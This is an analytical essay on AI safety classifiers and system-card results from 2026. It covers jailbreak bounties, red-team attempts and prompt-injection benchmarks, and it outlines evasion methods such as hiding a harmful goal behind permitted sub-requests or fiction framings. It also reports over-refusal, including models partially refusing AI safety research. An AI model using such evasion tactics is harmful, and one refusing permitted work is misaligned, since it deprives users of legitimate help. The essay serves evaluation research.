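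The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

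On a sample of the attackers' prompts, Claude's safety training reduced the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. An improved version of the classifiers did better on the same prompts, with a false-positive rate of only about 1.7% on Claude.ai traffic. A higher threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the classifiers must have become better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary requests. The size of the gain is uncertain because nobody had designed attacks against the improved version.

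Another version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger in a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

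*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which judges each answer together with the request that produced it. A probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal state, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. In about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious weakness, an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

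Comparing the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% exaggerates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a system of the older design that refused 0.073% of traffic. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in that system in 695,000 attempts. At the same rate, they would have found about four in the 198,000 attempts on the new system, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new system was probably better both at avoiding needless refusals and at resisting attacks, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

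### What Fable 5 was meant to block

Anthropic applied the same approach to cybersecurity when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners and is very good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and writing exploits (code that uses them). When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Users whose requests are blocked therefore often get a weaker answer rather than no answer.

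In its published rules, Anthropic sorts security work into four groups:

- prohibited use, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block
- high-risk dual use, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, which they should also block
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, which they should often allow
- benign use, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw, which they should allow

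Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the threshold model, a larger margin means a lower threshold, t.

Soon after the release, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier. The new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. This is a direct example of the trade-off, because Anthropic changed only the classifier. Anthropic does not report how many more false alarms the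 change causes.

### How costly were the false alarms?

Security researchers complained at once. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to write secure code triggered the filters. On release day, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the cyber and biology filters as apparently "quite sensitive".

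People are more likely to post about a request that fails than one that works, so these reports can't show how often the filters block requests. In contrast to these reports, the security company Endor Labs had no blocks in 200 coding tasks related to security.

SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran without any fallback to Opus 4.8. The remaining sessions, at most 5%, were not all false alarms, since they include correct blocks, as well as blocks for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The figure also averages over everyone, including people who never ask about security, so it could hide a larger effect on those who do, just as the 0.38-point average hid the effect on chemists.

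Frontier-Bench tests models on difficult tasks, such as writing code to rebuild a machine part in 3D. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on 42% of the benchmark with Fable 5. Many of these triggers were probably false alarms, because the benchmark measures ability, not misuse. With Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, the figure was 5%.

In return, Fable 5 was hard to misuse directly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in an internal test the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive tasks, though the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests the partner tried.

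### The change in Opus 5

Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. The main difference is that anyone may now use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic predicts that the classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5.

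To check the effect, Anthropic had a language model sort samples of real traffic. Opus 5's classifiers blocked far fewer searches for vulnerabilities in source code than Fable 5's did, but only slightly fewer in compiled programs. They also blocked much less purely defensive coding. In a set of clearly harmful examples, they caught nearly as many as Fable 5's did.

Another test measured resistance to attack by giving an attacking model without safety training 400 calls to Opus 5 for each task. The attacker was notified whenever the safeguards blocked it and could return to an earlier point to try something else. Software checked whether it had achieved a concrete harmful goal in an isolated test environment. The attacker rarely succeeded, and its success rate was about the same against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

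Three outside companies tried the same kinds of task on an earlier version of Opus 5:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | Completed one task, found no new universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Completed none |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task | Completed none |

Trajectory Labs succeeded with prompts written for that task, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to work widely. If the automated attempts are independent, a failure in all 150 is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% per attempt. Sixteen hours is also short compared with the 30 hours it took someone to find the one serious weakness in the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

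### A redrawn rule or better detection?

A developer can block fewer requests with almost the same measured protection by changing which requests count as harmful, without improving detection. Such a result therefore does not by itself show that the trade-off frontier has moved outward.

Suppose a classifier blocks 180 of 200 requests to search source code for vulnerabilities, and 95 of 100 requests for exploits. The developer then permits the searches, and the classifier stops blocking them. Total blocks fall by 65%, from 275 to 95, while the classifier still blocks 95% of requests for exploits. The classifier is no better at recognising either kind of request, and the searches it now lets through don't count as failures because the developer permits them.

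This explains why Opus 5 blocks fewer searches of source code. Blocks on ordinary defensive coding also fell, which is harder to explain because the rules for Fable 5 already classed that work as benign. Detection may have improved, and thezvi suspects that Anthropic improved the classifiers considerably. Or the old rule may have caused the false alarms indirectly. Fixing a flaw looks a lot like searching for one, so a classifier that has to block searches will also block some repairs. Once searches are allowed, confusing the two no longer causes blocks. Anthropic credits the revised policy for the reduction. The safety margin may also have shrunk, which would be a change in threshold.

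A later release helps separate these explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a model with the same rule on source code as Opus 5 but a wider safety margin.

| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | Largely blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blocks on defensive coding | Most | Fewest | In between |
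| Coverage of clearly harmful examples | High | Slightly lower than Fable 5 | Complete |

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 share a rule, and the one with the wider margin blocked more defensive work and caught more harmful requests, so the usual trade-off remained after the rule changed. But Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work than Fable 5 and missed none of the harmful examples. A threshold change alone could hardly have produced both results, so the new rule, better detection or both must have contributed.

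The published tests don't show how much the redrawn rule and the new classifier each contributed to the change, because none compared the old and new classifiers under the same rule. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison for weapons when they set several systems to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations and compared how often attackers beat them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic could run both classifiers on defensive work that doesn't resemble a search for vulnerabilities, such as reading server logs, with both set to catch the same share of harmful requests. Fewer false alarms from the new classifier would be good evidence of better detection. Without such a test, the redrawn rule is the better-supported explanation for most of the change.

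### What the new rule gives up

The new rule also lets attackers use the model to look for flaws in source code, and the code for much important software is public. In a test on open-source projects with safeguards off, Anthropic found that Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80% and about twice Opus 4.8's 38.5%. It was much weaker at exploitation, getting the highest score on 4 targets compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anyone can now use a model that finds flaws in public code about as well as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from this because they can fix the flaws they find, while the classifiers still block requests to write exploits.

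Much high-risk security work is legitimate only if the system's owner has authorised it, which a classifier can't check. Anthropic blocks that work whatever reason the user gives. This removes most of the benefit of lying about authorisation, but it also turns away every honest professional who hasn't joined its verification programme. The line between source code and compiled programs likewise depends mainly on the material the model is given rather than the user's stated purpose.

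Hiding the purpose of a request is harder to prevent. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the harmful objective. In ten sessions, the testers hid the objective and asked only for help that the policy allows. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four of those sessions they got one with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results on their own.

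## What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few dangerous subjects. On other subjects, refusals come from the model itself, and developers publish tests of what it refuses in the system card for each new model. Developers can test a model before release and switch its system prompt and safeguards on or off, which outside researchers usually can't do. They also write the test prompts, the policy and the grading rules, so a good score partly reflects what they chose to measure.

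### Five Claude models on the same prompts

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives both error rates for five models. Each prompt is a single message, and the harmful and benign sets cover the same 16 policy areas in the same seven languages. The benign prompts raise sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. Anthropic ran the tests through its API (the interface for programmers) without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service. It left out the classifiers and other safeguards that normally surround the models.

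| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

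In the API results, models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to have higher harmless response rates on harmful ones. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.1. Sonnet 5 over-refused most and had the second-lowest harmless response rate, while Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the results cover only four distinct models, and counting that pair once gives a correlation of 0.

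On claude.ai, the rank correlation for the four available models is 0.8. This is weak evidence of a strong trade-off, because two unrelated rankings of four models would have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

These correlations change easily. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic replaces Opus 4.8 with the new model and revises the claude.ai results for Fable 5, and the correlations become 0.2 on the API and 0 on claude.ai. Neither card is good evidence for or against a trade-off across models.

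The benign prompts are also so easy that they don't distinguish well between the models. On the API, even Sonnet 5 refused only about one in 170. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of these prompts but 57% of the benign protein-design prompts on the RefusalBench leaderboard. Part of that gap comes from the subject and part from Anthropic's filters, which the leaderboard includes and the card's test leaves out. A low rate in the card is therefore a poor guide to how often a biologist will be refused. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

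The Opus 5 card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model before release. The institute asked several models to help with AI safety research, with no classifiers running. Opus 5 never refused outright, but it partially refused in 11.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for Opus 4.8, 7.2% for Mythos 5 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's over-refusal rate counts only prompts that the model declined to engage with, so it could miss partial refusals.

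### What the claude.ai setting changes

Comparing the API with claude.ai is more informative than comparing models, because the model stays the same. For all four models that Anthropic tested in both settings, the harmless response rate and the over-refusal rate were higher on claude.ai than on the API. For Opus 5, the harmless response rate was 2.2 percentage points higher and the over-refusal rate was 0.38 points higher.

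The threshold model fits this well. If we treat the harmless response rate as the share of harmful prompts refused, Opus 5's threshold t falls from about 3.1 to 2.6, while its discrimination d hardly changes, from 4.9 to 4.8. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, t also falls and d rises slightly. Only Fable 5's d seems to fall, but its API over-refusal rate is so close to zero that a few more or fewer refusals would change the estimate considerably.

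The two settings also differ in their use of "thinking", or reasoning before the answer. Opus 5's API results average runs with and without thinking, while claude.ai always uses it. Some of the change could therefore come from thinking rather than the system prompt.

The comparison is cleaner for Fable 5.1 because it always uses thinking. Its harmless response rate rose from 94.67% on the API to 99.53% on claude.ai, and its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%. The system prompt apparently prevented about nine-tenths of the harmful responses but also caused the model to refuse a few benign prompts.

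Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose a service receives 100,000 benign requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 harmful ones. At Fable 5.1's rates, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause 340 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful answer prevented. With equal numbers of benign and harmful requests, it would prevent about 14 harmful answers for each needless refusal. The cards don't report the actual proportion of harmful requests, and a harmful answer can matter far more than a refusal that a user gets around by rephrasing.

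### Lower harmless response rates in newer models

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the models in its card and also the lowest harmless response rate. This looks like the usual trade-off, since the over-refusal rate fell from 0.09% in Opus 5 to zero in Fable 5.1, while the harmful response rate rose from 3.66% to 5.33%.

Over-refusal on these prompts, though, was already too low to fall much further. In the threshold model, raising Opus 5's threshold until its harmless response rate matched Fable 5.1's would lower over-refusal only from 0.09% to about 0.05%. The test can therefore measure how much harmlessness a less cautious model loses, but hardly any of the benefit to honest users. Benign prompts that the older models often refused would better test whether Fable 5.1 had become more helpful.

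Most of the extra failures involved illegal drugs, and smaller numbers involved disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail intended to reduce harm. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, so it counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

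A drug service might well consider some of these answers correct. The advice could make injecting safer for someone who will do it regardless of the model's answer, but might encourage someone who hasn't decided. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5.1 was easier to misuse. It shows that the problem with partial answers to dual-use requests, which Uppaal and colleagues found across 20 models, also appears when a request is plainly harmful.

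Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, rarely over-refused and had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. Opus 5 had scored lower than Opus 4.8 on harmful prompts while over-refusing less. Within the Opus line, the harmless response rate in single-message tests has fallen slightly but repeatedly as over-refusal has approached zero.

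### Conversations that escalate

Anthropic's multi-turn tests come closer to manipulation than the single-message harmful prompts, in which the user's aim is mostly clear. Its policy experts write a description of a user, including goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user in a conversation with the model under test. The simulated user tries to lead the model gradually towards a harmful outcome. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout.

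For elections and child safety, the Opus 5 card gives results for both kinds of test. These are the API rates.

| Model | Elections, single message | Elections, multi-turn | Child safety, single message | Child safety, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 99.95% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.33% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
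| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 89% |

Models that almost never failed on a single message failed in 7% to 14% of multi-turn conversations. Most of the differences between models are within the margins of error of three to six percentage points, so the multi-turn scores don't show which model is most resistant.

The gap between the columns also doesn't measure the framing shift m. The multi-turn tests use different requests, and a conversation offers several chances to fail, so more failures would be likely even if escalation had no effect. To isolate that effect, Anthropic would need to compare escalating conversations with ones of the same length in which the user repeated a plain request.

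With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5's multi-turn score for child safety rose from 86% to 99%, while its score for elections stayed at 91%. Anthropic had added instructions to the prompt specifically to address the child-safety failures. Over-refusal on single benign messages about child safety rose from 0.15% to 0.19%, well within the margin of error. The prompt may therefore have greatly reduced child-safety failures with little change in over-refusal.

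But the benign test again uses single messages. The multi-turn tests simulate users seeking something harmful, and the cards report no over-refusal rate for honest users who have long conversations about the same subjects. A teacher working through a child-protection policy might go from general questions to specific ones, much as the simulated attacker does. A model that refused whenever questions progressed this way would do better on the multi-turn tests, and the single-message over-refusal rate wouldn't show that it was also refusing people like the teacher.

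### Requests that look innocent

The most direct evidence in the cards about false context comes from Anthropic's policy experts, who also read the conversations. Anthropic lists Opus 5's susceptibility to "seemingly benign framings" as a continuing weakness. Across several subjects, failures clustered in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. In these cases, the model sometimes produced content it might have refused if the harmful purpose had been clearer.

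In child-safety tests, Opus 5 treated a request for research on abusers' tactics as prevention work and gave more detail than Anthropic wanted. It refused once later messages made a bad purpose clearer. The first request was dual-use, because people who work in prevention also ask for such research.

Opus 5 was more alert in the election tests. It refused to write social media posts reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic counts this as an improvement on Opus 4.8. But a novelist or media studies teacher could make the same request, and refusing them would be over-refusal. Anthropic's test material includes prompts with ambiguous context, which would be well suited to measuring this, but the card's main results on harmful requests describe the model's behaviour on those prompts without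 giving figures.

Opus 5 more often explained its refusals instead of declining flatly, which Anthropic considers mostly a good change. In one test on fake social media accounts, however, the explanation was so thorough that it could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect such accounts.

The reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to such framings than Mythos 5. The newer model was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the task an academic or historical exercise. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Anthropic found that its multi-turn scores were comparable to those of Mythos 5 overall, but worse for surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The claude.ai system prompt helped close these gaps.

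Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 then improved in conversations about biological weapons but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Each subject has its own grading rules, so averaging the scores wouldn't make sense.

### The automated behavioural audit

Anthropic also uses language models to investigate new ones. For the Opus 5 card, two investigator models worked from about 1,600 scenario descriptions and ran about 3,200 sessions with each model tested. An investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, provide tools and go back to try another approach. Mythos 5 then scored every session for several dozen kinds of behaviour.

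Three of these scores bear directly on the trade-off. One measures cooperation with human misuse, and another measures over-refusal. The third measures how readily a model accepts authorisation it can't verify and then does something it would otherwise decline, which is very close to being manipulated by false context.

In the audit, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison. It also over-refused less than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, though slightly more than Mythos 5. It thus improved on Opus 4.8 on both errors, whereas the single-message tests showed a trade-off between the two models. The audit shows a trade-off between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on both errors in the single-message tests. The audit covers many more situations, including work with tools and attempts at fraud, while Opus 5's extra failures on single messages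 came mainly from two subjects, illegal drugs and disordered eating.

Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, cooperated with misuse somewhat more than Opus 5 and accepted unverifiable authorisation more readily. This fits other results in its card, where it over-refused less than Opus 5 on single messages, gave more harmful responses to plain requests and was easier to persuade with a false claim of permission. A higher threshold for refusing would produce all three differences. But the two models differ in training and ability, so a larger framing shift or being worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could also have contributed.

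According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores of any model the company has tested, even though its harmless response rate on single messages was slightly below that of Opus 5. The audit covers many behaviors besides misuse, including dishonesty and recklessness, so these scores don't mean that Opus 5.5 is the hardest model to manipulate.

Audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The judge scores sessions even for behaviour they were never likely to produce, such as political propaganda in a conversation about personal finance, so a large change can look small in the overall average. Suppose a user claims special permission in 5% of sessions, and the average score for accepting such claims in those sessions rises from 2 to 6 out of 10 with a new model. If scores in the other sessions stay the same, the overall average rises by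 only 0.2. Claude models also act as both investigators and judge, and they may miss weaknesses they share with the model under test.

Anthropic repeated part of the audit with its classifiers switched on, which meant Opus 4.8 answered some of the flagged requests instead of Opus 5. The complete system scored worse on forbidden cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone because Opus 4.8 was more willing to help. Anthropic still considers the complete system safer, since Opus 4.8 is much less capable. The audit mostly measures willingness, and a weak model that helps readily may do less damage than a very capable one that is reluctant but eventually persuaded.

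### Coding and computer use

The clearest trade-off in the Opus 5 card appears in tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as writing harmful software, and 61 legitimate ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. The legitimate set included dual-use requests that Anthropic's policy permits. Anthropic ran every request ten times per model, without the classifiers.

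| Model | Refuses malicious requests | Completes legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

The models that refused more malicious requests also completed fewer legitimate ones, apart from a tie between the two Opus models. However, most of this pattern comes from Sonnet 5. The other three models differ by less than the equivalent of one malicious request.

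Compared with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 refused the equivalent of two more malicious requests and completed five fewer legitimate ones. Extra caution alone can't explain this difference. If every uncompleted legitimate request counts as a refusal, d is about 4.1 for Opus 5 and 2.8 for Sonnet 5. With a slightly lower threshold for refusing, Opus 5 could have matched Sonnet 5's refusal rate on malicious requests and still completed more than 99% of the legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 appears to be both more cautious and worse at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

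In Sonnet 5's card, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern in September. It helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models in its card and refused malicious ones at the lowest. Both releases therefore did better on one measure and worse on the other, in tests where a model acts with tools and production safeguards are switched off.

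The Opus 5 card reports refusal rates on 112 malicious computer-use tasks, in which the model operates a desktop or a command line. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8 and 84.68% for Sonnet 5. Much of the gain came from tasks that involved compiling information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The test included no legitimate tasks, so Opus 5 may have become better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, or more reluctant to handle personal information in general. Sonnet 5 was the most cautious model in Claude Code but among the less cautious here, so caution in one kind of work again did not reliably predict caution in another.

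### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, Astra did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add needless or judgmental warnings to its answers.

That result is consistent with the frontier having moved outward. But as with GPT-5 and o3, OpenAI compared finished products that differ in much more than safety training, so the result shows that both kinds of error can fall between releases, but not which change caused the drop.

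The harmful conversations come from a set that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built it from difficult examples in real use that its existing models didn't yet handle well, so the test is harder than a list of obvious requests. A model gets credit if neither its answer nor its actions break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Choosing prompts that older models failed can also make a newer one look safer than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all harmful prompts, independently of each other. On the prompts that the old model failed, it will score 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is safer overall. The effect would be smaller in practice because real models share many failures. OpenAI had introduced the benchmark before Astra, but the benchmark could still exaggerate progress over any model whose failures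 were used to select the prompts.

OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests. The tests use a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI calls lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected". Astra's large lead over Sol on cyber jailbreaks would therefore probably be smaller if attackers designed a new attack for each model.

Two features of the tests make the improvement more credible. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. OpenAI also ran multi-turn tests with attackers that adapted to Astra's replies and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models in these tests, which counted a model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

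The card also covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose. Astra handled these better than its predecessor. This is useful evidence about hidden intent, but it measures how well a model notices signs of danger that accumulate across a conversation, and a person who wants to deceive the model would try to leave no such signs.

OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, for example on eating disorders and age-restricted goods. Astra scored higher than Sol in all six categories of the tests for teenagers. Those tests measure whether the model keeps to the stricter limits, but not how often a teenager with a harmless question gets too little help or how often the system treats an adult as a child. The stricter limits for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk raise the same problem,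 which an average over all users could hide.

### Comparing figures from different cards

Scores from different developers are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Anthropic measures whether responses to harmful requests, most of them clear-cut, facilitated the harm, and separately whether the model declined to engage with benign requests. OpenAI measures whether an answer or action broke its policy, and how helpful the model was with legitimate requests. An answer that engages with a benign question but leaves out what the user needs would pass Anthropic's test but lose credit for helpfulness on OpenAI's. Each developer also grades against its own policy, so an answer about safer drug use could count as a failure for one and a success for the other.

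In *GPT 5.5*, a review on the thezvi blog, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests for that model recorded only whether an answer violated policy. Mowshowitz would rather know whether the answer helped or harmed the user.

A safety score can depend as much on the mix of prompts as on the model. For example, a model that responds safely to 99% of easy harmful prompts and 80% of difficult ones would score 97.1% if a tenth of the prompts were difficult, but 89.5% if half were. A developer that works hard to find its model's failures will publish worse numbers than one that doesn't, so a reader who compares the numbers directly will rate the more careful developer lower.

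The same problem affects cards from one developer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmless response rate of 99.78% in its 2025 card, higher than any API result in the table for Opus 5 and its contemporaries. The later models were not necessarily less safe, because Anthropic introduced harder safeguard tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has continued to update its prompts. In the Fable 5.1 card, it also replaced its test of influence operations with one that counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure, so a model could score lower on the new test without behaving differently.

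A model's scores can change from one card to the next even when the test appears to be the same. On claude.ai, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% and an over-refusal rate of 0.49% in the July card, and 99.54% and 0.59% in the September card. Its rate of harmful responses therefore fell by about two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations, but the claude.ai figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are identical in both cards, and new test prompts for all models would probably have changed those too. A revised system prompt for Fable 5 is one possible explanation, and would fit the rise in both its harmless response rate and its over-refusal rate.

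Comparisons within one card are safer because the developer normally runs all the models on the same prompts with the same grader. However, OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released. Anthropic combines results with and without thinking for models that offer both, and uses only results with thinking for the others, so two models in the same column may have run under different settings.

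A test that several developers share would remove some of these difficulties, and one exists for prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads). The security company Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several model developers. It contains 1,130 attacks that worked against a range of models. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

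Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because the competition that supplied the attacks had used it as a target. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards running, while the Claude models had none. The results cover only attacks, so they don't show whether the more resistant agents also ignored instructions they should have followed.
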